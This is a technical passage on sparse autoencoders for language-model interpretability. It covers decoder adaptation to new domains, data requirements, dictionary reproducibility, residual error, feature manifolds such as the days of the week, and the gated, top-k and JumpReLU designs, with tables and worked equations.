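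$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\Delta^2 \;\leq\; \text{extra error} \;\leq\; \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_d}{2}\Delta^2$$

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the average squared sizes of the activations along their strongest and weakest directions, and γ is the drop in average squared size from the *r*th direction to the next.

In two dimensions with *r* = 1, suppose the average squared size is 4 along one direction and 1 along the perpendicular. Projecting onto the stronger direction leaves an error of 1. If the dictionary's direction is off by 30 degrees, Δ² is 0.5 and both bounds on the added error equal 0.75, so the error rises to 1.75.

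The method collects about 2,000 activations from the new text, without labels, and adapts the decoder in two steps:

- It rotates the dictionary so that its strongest directions line up with those of the new activations.
- It refits the individual decoder directions to reduce reconstruction error, with penalties that keep them close to the rotated dictionary and its alignment.

Both steps have exact solutions, so they need no gradient training. The whole adaptation takes about half a second for GPT-2 Small.

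Lim and colleagues compared this with other remedies on texts including financial filings. The table shows how much the language model's loss changed when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations. Values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Tokens from the new text | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | none | 0.0089 | 0.0170 |
| Original text, with more weight on rare cases | none | 0.0145 | 0.0167 |
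| Fine-tuning | 5 million | 0.0068 | 0.0131 |
| Training from scratch | 100 million | 0.0065 | 0.0261 |
| Second SAE trained on the error | 100 million | 0.0098 | 0.0152 |
| Adapted decoder | about 2,000 | 0.0037 | 0.0098 |

The adapted decoder did best for both models. It adds no latents, so the improvement cannot come from extra capacity, and some of the original SAE's error must come from decoder directions that fit poorly. It is less clear how much of that error is due to the change of text, because refitting a decoder might also help on the original text. The benefit was smaller on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the method reduced the change in loss only from 0.0652 to 0.0602 on prompts designed to elicit false answers.

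The theory explains only part of the improvement. It concerns projection onto a limited set of directions, while an SAE for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents combines a few directions chosen separately for each activation. Lim and colleagues tested rotation and refitting separately on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of a model's MLP from its input. Rotation alone closed the faithfulness gap completely, but removing the most important latents then affected the model's answers much less than before, a sign that the explanation had become less faithful. Refitting alone left most of the gap open but cut the change in loss from 0.0473 to 0.0058. Using both steps cut the change in loss to 0.0014.

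Keeping the encoder also has drawbacks. A latent still fires on the same text, so its description still seems to fit, but it now adds a different direction to the reconstruction. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this may change the latent's meaning and its effect on the model. The encoder also cannot detect a feature it has no latent for.

For Pythia-1.4B, an SAE trained from scratch on the filings reconstructed activations worse than the original broad SAE. This is an exception to the pattern in the medical study, so narrow training text does not guarantee better reconstruction.

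Giving more weight to rare cases did not help consistently either. Lim and colleagues credit this approach partly to *Decoding Dark Matter*. Instead of the average loss, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{t \cdot \text{loss}}\right]$$

A positive *t* gives more weight to examples with a high loss. With *t* = 1, an activation with a loss of 4 has about 20 times the influence of one with a loss of 1. But the SAE in this comparison was trained only on its original text, and reweighting cannot add features that the text does not contain. The comparison therefore does not test SAEs that combine this weighting with text from the right domain.

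### How much text an SAE needs

A small domain may not provide the hundreds of millions of tokens that researchers usually train SAEs on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from general web text and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million.

Each latent in a dictionary was paired with one in the reference SAE twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a strict match if both pairings give the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B with BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of the top-k design that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. The loss recovered and interpretability scores are for SAEs with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active.

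| Training activations | Loss recovered | Automated interpretability | Both pairings agree | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | reference | reference |

An SAE trained on a tenth of the data reconstructs activations almost as well as the reference, and its latents are equally interpretable by the automated score, yet fewer than a third of them strictly match the reference's latents. A researcher relying on these two scores would not see that most of the directions are still changing. Standard ReLU SAEs matched the reference more often, with the match rate rising from 28% at 5 million activations to 47% at 50 million.

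If the medical SAEs behaved like these SAEs, their roughly 49 million training tokens were enough for good reconstruction but not for a stable set of latents, though a narrow domain might need less data. The result also means that a broad SAE trained on the same number of tokens, which the medical study lacked, would have been a reasonable control.

Some of the rise in matches may come from longer training rather than more varied data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048, which would give the smallest run only about 1% as many steps as the reference.

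The choice of activations mattered as well as the number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. This method favored unusual activations, which were 29% longer on average at the smallest budget. It gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. For the SAE in the table's top row, loss recovered was 0.951 instead of 0.979. The worse reconstruction may be partly because the SAE trained on unusual activations fired fewer latents in the test, averaging 51 compared with 80.

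### Different dictionaries from the same text

Even unlimited data would not guarantee that SAEs learn the same features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features under certain conditions, including that every lowest-loss solution contains the same features and that training reaches such a solution.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how similar dictionaries are when only the random starting weights differ. They trained two top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M activations from the same 8 billion tokens, in the same order. Only 42% of the latents matched by the same strict criterion. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% matched.

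In their study of training data, Ghosh and colleagues probably started their SAEs from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matching latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had differed. Their match rates may therefore be higher than those for independent training runs.

Paulo and Belrose also found that longer training increased the overlap, in line with the results of Ghosh and colleagues, but that wider dictionaries and a larger number of active latents reduced it. A researcher who widens an SAE to capture rare features may therefore get a less reproducible dictionary. Top-k SAEs reconstruct activations better at a given L0 than standard ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but they overlapped less, so better reconstruction does not imply more stable latents.

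The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had good descriptions. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE seemed to detect short groups of letters within longer words, often in languages other than English. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others.

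In the example of the London boroughs, another SAE of the same width, trained on the same text, might have had latents for a different set of boroughs, so one training run cannot show which features a broad SAE cannot learn. Two broad SAEs can differ in more than half of their latents, so differences between the latents of a medical SAE and a broad one are not necessarily an effect of the medical text.

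## Structure that fixed directions cannot capture

Crowding, nesting, rarity and unsuitable training text can all cause errors in an SAE even when every feature is a fixed direction. A competing explanation is that some features in language models are not fixed directions. Toy data usually satisfies the linear representation hypothesis because the experimenter builds each activation by adding up fixed directions, but a language model's activations need not have this structure.

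A feature might need two or more dimensions, as a position on a circle does. Part of the activation might also be dense, meaning spread over so many directions that no sum of a few latents can reproduce it.

### Error that a wider dictionary leaves behind

As SAEs get wider, their reconstruction error on language-model activations falls along a curve that seems to level off above zero. Leo Gao and colleagues, who found this in 2024, suspected that the activations contain a dense component such as random noise, which sparse codes handle badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if noise is spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, a top-*K* code, in which *K* latents can fire, captures at most roughly *K* ln(*k*)/*k* of the noise. With *K* = 60 and *k* = 4,000, that is about 12%.

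*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studies the error vector, *e* = *a* − *â*, in public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It uses 150,000 activations to fit the matrix *B* that best predicts the error from the activation, then tests *B* on 97,000 others. The part that *B* predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

For example, suppose two features have perpendicular directions and the SAE has a latent only for feature 1. The error is then the activation's component along feature 2, which a matrix can compute exactly from the activation. If the latent for feature 1 also wrongly stays off whenever that feature's strength is below 0.5, it adds a second error along feature 1. This error grows with the feature's strength up to 0.5 and then drops to zero, which no matrix can reproduce.

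Across the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, *B* explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They fitted curves to the unexplained variance at different widths for SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the fitted values.

| Part of the unexplained variance | 16,384 latents | About 1 million latents | Unlimited width (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
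| Linear error that more latents remove | 0.125 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Linear error that remains | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Nonlinear error | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Total | 0.311 | 0.219 | 0.186 |

The linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows, while the nonlinear error stays level and makes up a growing share of the total. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear error stayed level in the middle layers of two models. In other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, though they had few SAEs to compare.

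They infer that the removable part consists of features the SAE does not yet have latents for. This would fit the finding that SAEs trained on one domain have smaller linear error. They attribute the remaining linear error mostly to a dense component.

Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear error comes from wrong directions or strengths in the SAE itself, rather than from nonlinear features. To test this, they used SAE reconstructions as stand-in activations, since they knew which directions these contained. Noise added to the stand-in activations correlated with their estimate of the dense component at 0.98, and noise added to the SAE's output correlated with the nonlinear error at 0.90.

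The same test failed on activations made from 100,000 random directions, even without noise. The method therefore depends on some structure that SAE latents have but random directions lack. The failure also suggests that toy data made from random directions is a poor imitation of a language model, whether or not the model's features are linear.

Other experiments suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. Both parts of the error harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

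If the SAE causes the nonlinear error, a better encoder might reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, which selects the active latents step by step for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed.

This is evidence that the encoder is not the direct cause, but the SAE as a whole still could be. The dictionary stayed the same, and on toy data a better encoder had also helped little when the dictionary was wrong. The nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active latents, so a budget of 60 active latents may be too low. Some features may be linearly represented without being linearly accessible, a distinction that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also draws.

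Engels and colleagues also report that a linear function of the activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly, which they call reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. Such a function must exist if the features are perpendicular and each has a fixed strength when active. It adds up the squared strengths of the active features.

However, some curved features would also pass this test. Suppose the seven days of the week lie on a circle and also share a direction that marks them as days. Every day then has the same squared length, which a function that uses only the shared direction predicts exactly.

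The split into linear and nonlinear error has the same limitation. If a circular feature has a plane to itself and the SAE has no latents for it, the error is the activation's projection onto that plane. A matrix can compute this projection, so the missing feature counts as linear error. We therefore can't use either part of the error to determine whether the model's features are fixed directions.

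### Days on a circle

Individual concepts give more direct evidence. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. A circle suits the days of the week because it places Sunday next to Monday and makes each step to the next day the same rotation, about 51 degrees. On a straight line from Monday to Sunday, those two days would be farthest apart. The same study found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as which day comes two days after Monday.

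Researchers call this kind of curved shape a feature manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found others in Llama-3.1-8B, including ones for age, temperature and color.

An SAE can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly with four latents pointing east, north, west and south. Manifolds such as circles are therefore a weak explanation for the error that remains in very wide SAEs, unless they take up so many active latents that too few are left for other features. They better explain why some latents are hard to interpret, because splitting the circle into pieces lowers the SAE's loss.

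On a circle of radius 1, the point halfway between east and north is (0.71, 0.71). To represent it, the east and north latents must each fire at 0.71, for an L1 norm of 1.41. A latent pointing directly at it would only need to fire at 1. If the latents are evenly spaced and each point uses its two nearest, adding latents lowers the average L1 norm as follows:

| Latents | Angle between neighbors | Average L1 norm |
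|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.01 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so only the penalty improves. Using many latents in this way is called tiling.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath trained SAEs on points from a circle. Each latent fired on one arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens.

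### What tiling would do to wider SAEs

Tiling is one way for latents to pile up on common features as an SAE gets wider. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, this happens when β, which sets how fast extra latents reduce the error, is smaller than α, which sets how fast features become rarer. The number of features that an SAE with *N* latents discovers then grows as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

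With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide finds only five times as many features. In a simulation where just one very common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Whether this happens depends heavily on the shape. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, with all points at the same distance from the center, the loss was still falling at more than 10,000 latents, and β was about 0.05. But when the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping at about two per dimension.

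The encoder probably explains the difference. Suppose a latent points east and has a bias of −0.9. At radius 1 it fires within 26 degrees of east, at radius 2 it fires within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. A latent with no bias fires over the same half of the circle at every radius, so it cannot pick out a small arc. Michaud and colleagues consider a varying radius more realistic than a fixed one, and call it probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not cause this problem in practice.

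Their estimates of α are inconclusive. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents fire in Gemma Scope SAEs. But their formula says frequency should fall as rank^−(1+α), and the measured frequencies fell as rank^−0.57 to rank^−0.74, which would make α negative. Estimates based on how language models improve with size, which they call highly speculative, range from 0.07 to 0.34.

They also searched for tiling directly. If many latents tiled a low-dimensional shape, neighboring latents would point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, very few did. Some SAEs had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbor, but in the SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbors were dead.

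This makes massive tiling of simple shapes unlikely in those SAEs. Modest tiling is still possible, since eight latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to their neighbors.

### Manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B

In the strongest test on a language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, including standard ReLU, top-k and JumpReLU, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of general text. They kept only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

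By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. The group may have no more latents than the space the manifold sits in has dimensions, so a circle gets two. This limit is a little too strict for a circle centered on zero, which needs at least three latents because their activations cannot be negative.

For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The score kept rising well past the manifold's number of dimensions before it leveled off. All the SAE designs spread each manifold over many overlapping, partly redundant latents instead of giving the compact solution. They call this dilution.

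The same problem appeared in top-k SAEs trained on synthetic data, which mixed 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when about four latents could fire. When fewer could fire, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when more could, redundant latents fired for each point. Toy data with curved features can therefore reproduce some of the problems seen in language models.

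Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds also explain why training runs produce different dictionaries. Rotating every latent in a ring of 24 by a few degrees leaves the ring working equally well, so each run can settle on a different set. A system of sparse fixed directions should give runs less room to differ. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that such a system is "rigid" if the inputs are varied enough. But dictionaries may also differ because SAE training fails to find the right directions, and Bhalla and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other.

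Some of the dilution may correctly describe the model, which might represent a year's final digit and its decade as separate features. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in one particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

### A ring or seven directions

The days of the week, the standard example of a manifold, may not form a continuous one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether activations between those for the days carry any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B.

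They moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect on the model's output. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Moving the activation at layer 28, close to the output, gave a smoother change. Smooth steering results, which Bhalla and colleagues also report for days, are therefore weak evidence that the model treats the circle as continuous.

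There was little evidence that points between two days on the circle represent times of day, with late Monday close to Tuesday. Mentioning a time shifted the activation along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move off the circle, along the direction that separated late from early times, changed it by one to two hours.

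Ambiguous sentences did not produce activations in the gaps either. When a sentence was undecided between Monday and Tuesday, the activation still pointed toward one of the days but was 21–27% closer to the center. In web text, the activations also formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused for all seven days alike.

This is close to what the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Each day has its own fixed direction, though the directions are unusually similar, and the strength along each one falls as the model becomes less certain. An SAE with one latent per day would then represent the days correctly, even though Bhalla and colleagues' definition would count it as failing to capture the circle. Their SAEs did have latents that each responded to a single day.

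Gupta and colleagues trained no SAEs, and they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses. Days are also discrete. Color and temperature are better candidates for true manifolds because they vary continuously, but nobody has yet run the same tests on them.

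## Gated, top-k and JumpReLU designs

Some of an SAE's error on language-model activations comes from the L1 penalty and would occur even if every feature were a fixed direction. In 2024, researchers trained gated, top-k, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs on language models. These designs either apply the penalty to only part of the encoder or drop it. All four keep the standard decoder and change how the encoder separates active latents from inactive ones.

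### Shrinkage

Suppose a feature is present at strength 2, and one latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. If the latent's activation is *x* and the L1 coefficient is 1, the loss is

$$(2 - x)^2 + x$$

The derivative of the loss is −2(2 − *x*) + 1, which is zero at *x* = 1.5. The loss there is 1.75, compared with 2 at the correct value, *x* = 2, so training favors an activation that is 25% too low.

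For a feature of strength *c* and a coefficient λ, the same calculation gives

$$x = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2)$$

Strong and weak features lose the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 10 loses 5%, a feature of strength 1 loses half, and a feature of strength 0.5 disappears.

When several latents are active, the loss of strength also depends on the angles between them. If the columns of *D* are the directions of the active latents and **1** is a vector of ones, the best activations are

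$$f = (D^\top D)^{-1}\left(D^\top a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathbf{1}\right)$$

as long as they all come out positive. For two latents whose directions have a dot product of *s*, each activation is too low by λ/(2(1 + *s*)). This is λ/2 if they are perpendicular but λ if they are 120 degrees apart, because such latents partly cancel and lowering both adds little error.

A penalty on the number of active latents keeps strong activations at their correct strength. Suppose each active latent adds λ to the loss, whatever its strength. Leaving a latent off adds *c*² in squared error, while turning it on at its correct strength, *c*, adds λ. The best activation is therefore *c* if *c* is above √λ, and zero otherwise. *AbsTopK* (2025) derives the designs' activation functions from penalties in this way. ReLU corresponds to an L1 penalty, and JumpReLU and top-k correspond to penalties on the number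 of active latents.

### One set of readings through each encoder

An encoder has to detect which features are present and estimate how strong they are, and a standard SAE uses one number for both. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that the L1 penalty helps with detection but harms estimation.

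A latent's pre-activation is its value before the activation function. Interference can make the pre-activation positive when the latent's feature is absent, and ReLU lets every positive value through. Lowering the encoder bias blocks these false activations, but it also reduces the latent's activation by the same amount when the feature is present.

The table shows this for two activation vectors, A and B, and five latents. A contains the first three features, at strengths 3.0, 1.6 and 0.9, and B contains only the first, at strength 2.0. All the other readings are interference.

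| Encoder | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-activations) | 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, −0.3 |
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0 | 2.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU with the bias lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 1.1, 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Gated, with a gate bias of −0.5 | 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-k, with *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.6, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
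| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 | 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, with *k* = 2 | 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0, 0 | 2.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The four newer encoders all average two active latents here, and none shrinks a true reading. Top-k has to keep exactly two latents each time, so it misses a feature in A and keeps a false reading in B. The other three give the same correct output but set the cutoff differently during training.

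### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE computes detection and strength along separate paths and multiplies the results:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{gate} > 0] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{mag}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{mag})$$

$$\pi_{gate} = W_{gate}(a - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

The gate, **1**[·], is 1 for latents with a positive gate reading and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Both paths use the same encoder directions, and each latent has its own scale and bias for strength, so the design needs only two extra numbers per latent. Fully separate paths would make the SAE 50% larger, and did slightly worse in a test.

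The loss has three terms:

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate})\|_1 + \|a - \hat{a}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}))\|_2^2$$

The gate is a step function with no slope, so the main reconstruction error provides no gradient for the gate bias. The L1 penalty does, but it only pushes gates to close. The third term, an auxiliary loss, counteracts this by training the gate readings to reconstruct the activation. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that these readings, which the L1 penalty shrinks, cannot distort the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy made reconstruction worse.

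In the example, the positive gate readings for A are 2.5, 1.1 and 0.4. The L1 penalty applies to these readings, while the latents still output 3.0, 1.6 and 0.9.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and standard SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. A gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute to train, so they gave the standard SAEs 50% more latents. They measured shrinkage by γ, the number that the reconstructions must be divided by to minimize their squared error. An unbiased SAE has a γ of 1, while an SAE that outputs 1.5 when it should output 2 has a γ of 0.75. The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-7B, where the standard SAEs had 196,608 latents and the gated ones had 131,072.

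| Activations | Design | L0 | Added loss | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Standard | 10.4 | 1.385 | 91.9% | 0.773 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 10.0 | 0.563 | 96.7% | 1.003 |
| Residual stream | Standard | 27.8 | 0.486 | 97.2% | 0.879 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 28.0 | 0.251 | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| MLP output | Standard | 24.5 | 0.025 | 82.7% | 0.869 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 0.018 | 87.8% | 1.004 |

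On the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, the gated SAE halved the added loss with about 28 active latents. The improvement looks small in percentage terms because zeroing the residual stream raises the model's loss from 2.54 to 19.59. Shrinkage was worst in the sparsest standard SAEs, as expected, because they need a larger λ.

At other settings, some of the gated SAE's gains come from having fewer dead latents. At an L0 of about 124 in the same layer, only 12% of the standard SAE's latents were live, compared with almost all of the gated SAE's.

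Shrinkage was a small part of the problem. In the one-layer model, freezing a trained standard SAE and learning only a new scale and bias for the strength of each latent removed the shrinkage but closed only a little of the gap to the gated SAEs. Most of the improvement must therefore come from better directions and better selection of active latents.

To compare the dictionaries alone, they replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, which selects latents step by step. The best gated dictionary was then only marginally better than the best standard one, so much of the gated design's advantage seems to come from its encoder. The best standard dictionary came from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents. Standard SAEs trained with about 10 had worse dictionaries, even in tests that allowed only 10 active latents. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's later finding that SAEs learn wrong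 directions when L0 is too low, though the stronger L1 penalty in these SAEs could also be responsible.

In a blind study, raters judged 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as not interpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The raters were the researchers or their colleagues, and the researchers concluded only that the two designs were similarly interpretable.

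### Top-k SAEs and dead latents

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, an OpenAI study first released in 2024, dropped the sparsity penalty. They used a method from 2013 that keeps the *k* largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(a - b_{dec}))$$

The main loss of a top-k autoencoder is just the squared reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the active latents toward zero. The experimenter also sets L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that gives the desired value.

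However, gradients in a top-*k* SAE reach only the *k* latents that the encoder keeps. A latent that is never among the top *k* gets no gradient, so it stays dead. In tests with no remedy, up to 90% of latents died. Standard SAEs can also have many dead latents. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were live.

The earlier remedy was resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new starting weights. It complicates comparisons, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that it also raised L0. Gao and colleagues used two other methods:

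- At the start of training, each latent's encoder direction is the same as its decoder direction, so the latent responds to the direction it adds.
- An auxiliary loss, called AuxK, trains dead latents on the error that the live ones leave behind.

A latent counts as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. At each step, the 512 dead latents with the highest pre-activations produce a reconstruction *ê* of the error *e* = *a* − *â*. The full loss is

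$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Training dead latents to reconstruct the SAE's leftover error gives them a gradient toward something the SAE is missing, and uses about 10% more compute. Koriagin and colleagues later trained a second SAE on the same target for a new domain.

To test for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the activations that gave the lowest error. In standard SAEs, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's output. In top-k SAEs, the differences were smaller and not biased in either direction. Using the best activations closed only part of the gap between the two designs, which agrees with the frozen-SAE test for gated SAEs.

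On GPT-2 Small, with 131,072 latents, top-k SAEs added less loss at a given L0 than standard SAEs, gated SAEs and ProLU (an early design with learned thresholds). Their reconstruction error was about the same as that of gated SAEs. Their advantage over standard SAEs grew with dictionary size.

The interpretability test described when each latent fires using short patterns of tokens, such as a phrase with one word left open. At a similar L0, the patterns' recall (the share of a latent's firings they predicted) was at least 1.5 times as high for top-k latents as for standard ones, and their precision was at least 0.9 times as high. This suggests that top-k removes many weak, spurious firings. But such patterns can describe only simple latents, and Gao and colleagues report that many randomly chosen firings, especially in GPT-4, were not yet cleanly interpretable.

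### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

The largest SAE in the same study had 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. With both remedies, only 7% of its latents were dead.

Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the model's loss to that expected of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Yet the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss on a scale where zeroing the activations scores 0%.

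The two figures describe the same loss. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a harmful reconstruction scores well by comparison. The compute comparison instead makes the harm look larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, cutting compute to a tenth would raise the loss by only 12%. The compute comparison also measures only average loss, so it does not show that GPT-4 with the SAE has the abilities of a smaller model.

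The SAE could probably have done better, because Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train it to convergence. More width would also help, though only up to a point. Their fitted curve for GPT-4 SAEs implies that, even at unlimited width, a fraction of about

$$e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

of the variance stays unexplained. That is 20% with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. For 60 active latents the formula gives 0.189, very close to the 0.186 that Engels and colleagues extrapolated for Gemma-2-9B. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the models differ and both values are extrapolations.

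With *k* fixed at 32, SAEs trained on larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. An SAE width that works well for a small model is therefore likely to give a higher error on a large one.

### JumpReLU SAEs

Much the same Google DeepMind team that developed gated SAEs soon proposed a simpler encoder. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold θ. A pre-activation above the threshold passes unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The loss penalizes the number of active latents directly:

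$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_0$$

The thresholds are difficult to train because a slight change in one has no effect on most activations, whose readings are too far from it for the latent to switch on or off. The derivative of the loss with respect to a threshold is therefore zero for almost every training example.

The average loss over all activations does change smoothly, however. Raising a threshold a little turns the latent off for the few activations whose readings are just above it. Each of them saves λ but increases the reconstruction error. The researchers show that, for latent *i* with pre-activation *z_i*, the gradient of the average loss is

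$$\left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (a - \hat{a})$$

Here *p_i*(θ_i) is the density of readings at the threshold, and *I_i* is the increase in squared error when the latent turns off there. For a feature that no other latent covers, *I_i* equals θ_i². The gradient is then zero at θ_i = √λ, the same cutoff as in the shrinkage calculation. With λ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5, the value used in the table of encoders.

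Training estimates this gradient from a batch using only the readings inside a narrow window around each threshold. The forward pass uses the real jump, while the backward pass replaces it with a finite slope inside the window, a substitution called a straight-through estimator. A narrower window contains fewer readings and gives noisier estimates, but a wider one adds bias. A width of 0.001 worked well when the researchers scaled activations to a mean squared length of 1.

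The sparsity penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn from reconstruction error alone, so the penalty does not push them to shrink activations.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and top-k SAEs on three kinds of activation at each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently increased the model's loss less than gated SAEs did, and they matched top-k SAEs or, often, did slightly better. The researchers call the design a mild improvement. JumpReLU and top-k SAEs had few dead latents, but in gated SAEs trained with the original loss, about 40% of latents were dead at layer 20.

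Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and found the three designs similarly interpretable. An automated study of 154 SAEs, with 1,000 latents from each, found small differences in average score between the designs and much larger variation within each design. It tested descriptions on the same passages that a language model had used to write them, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new text.

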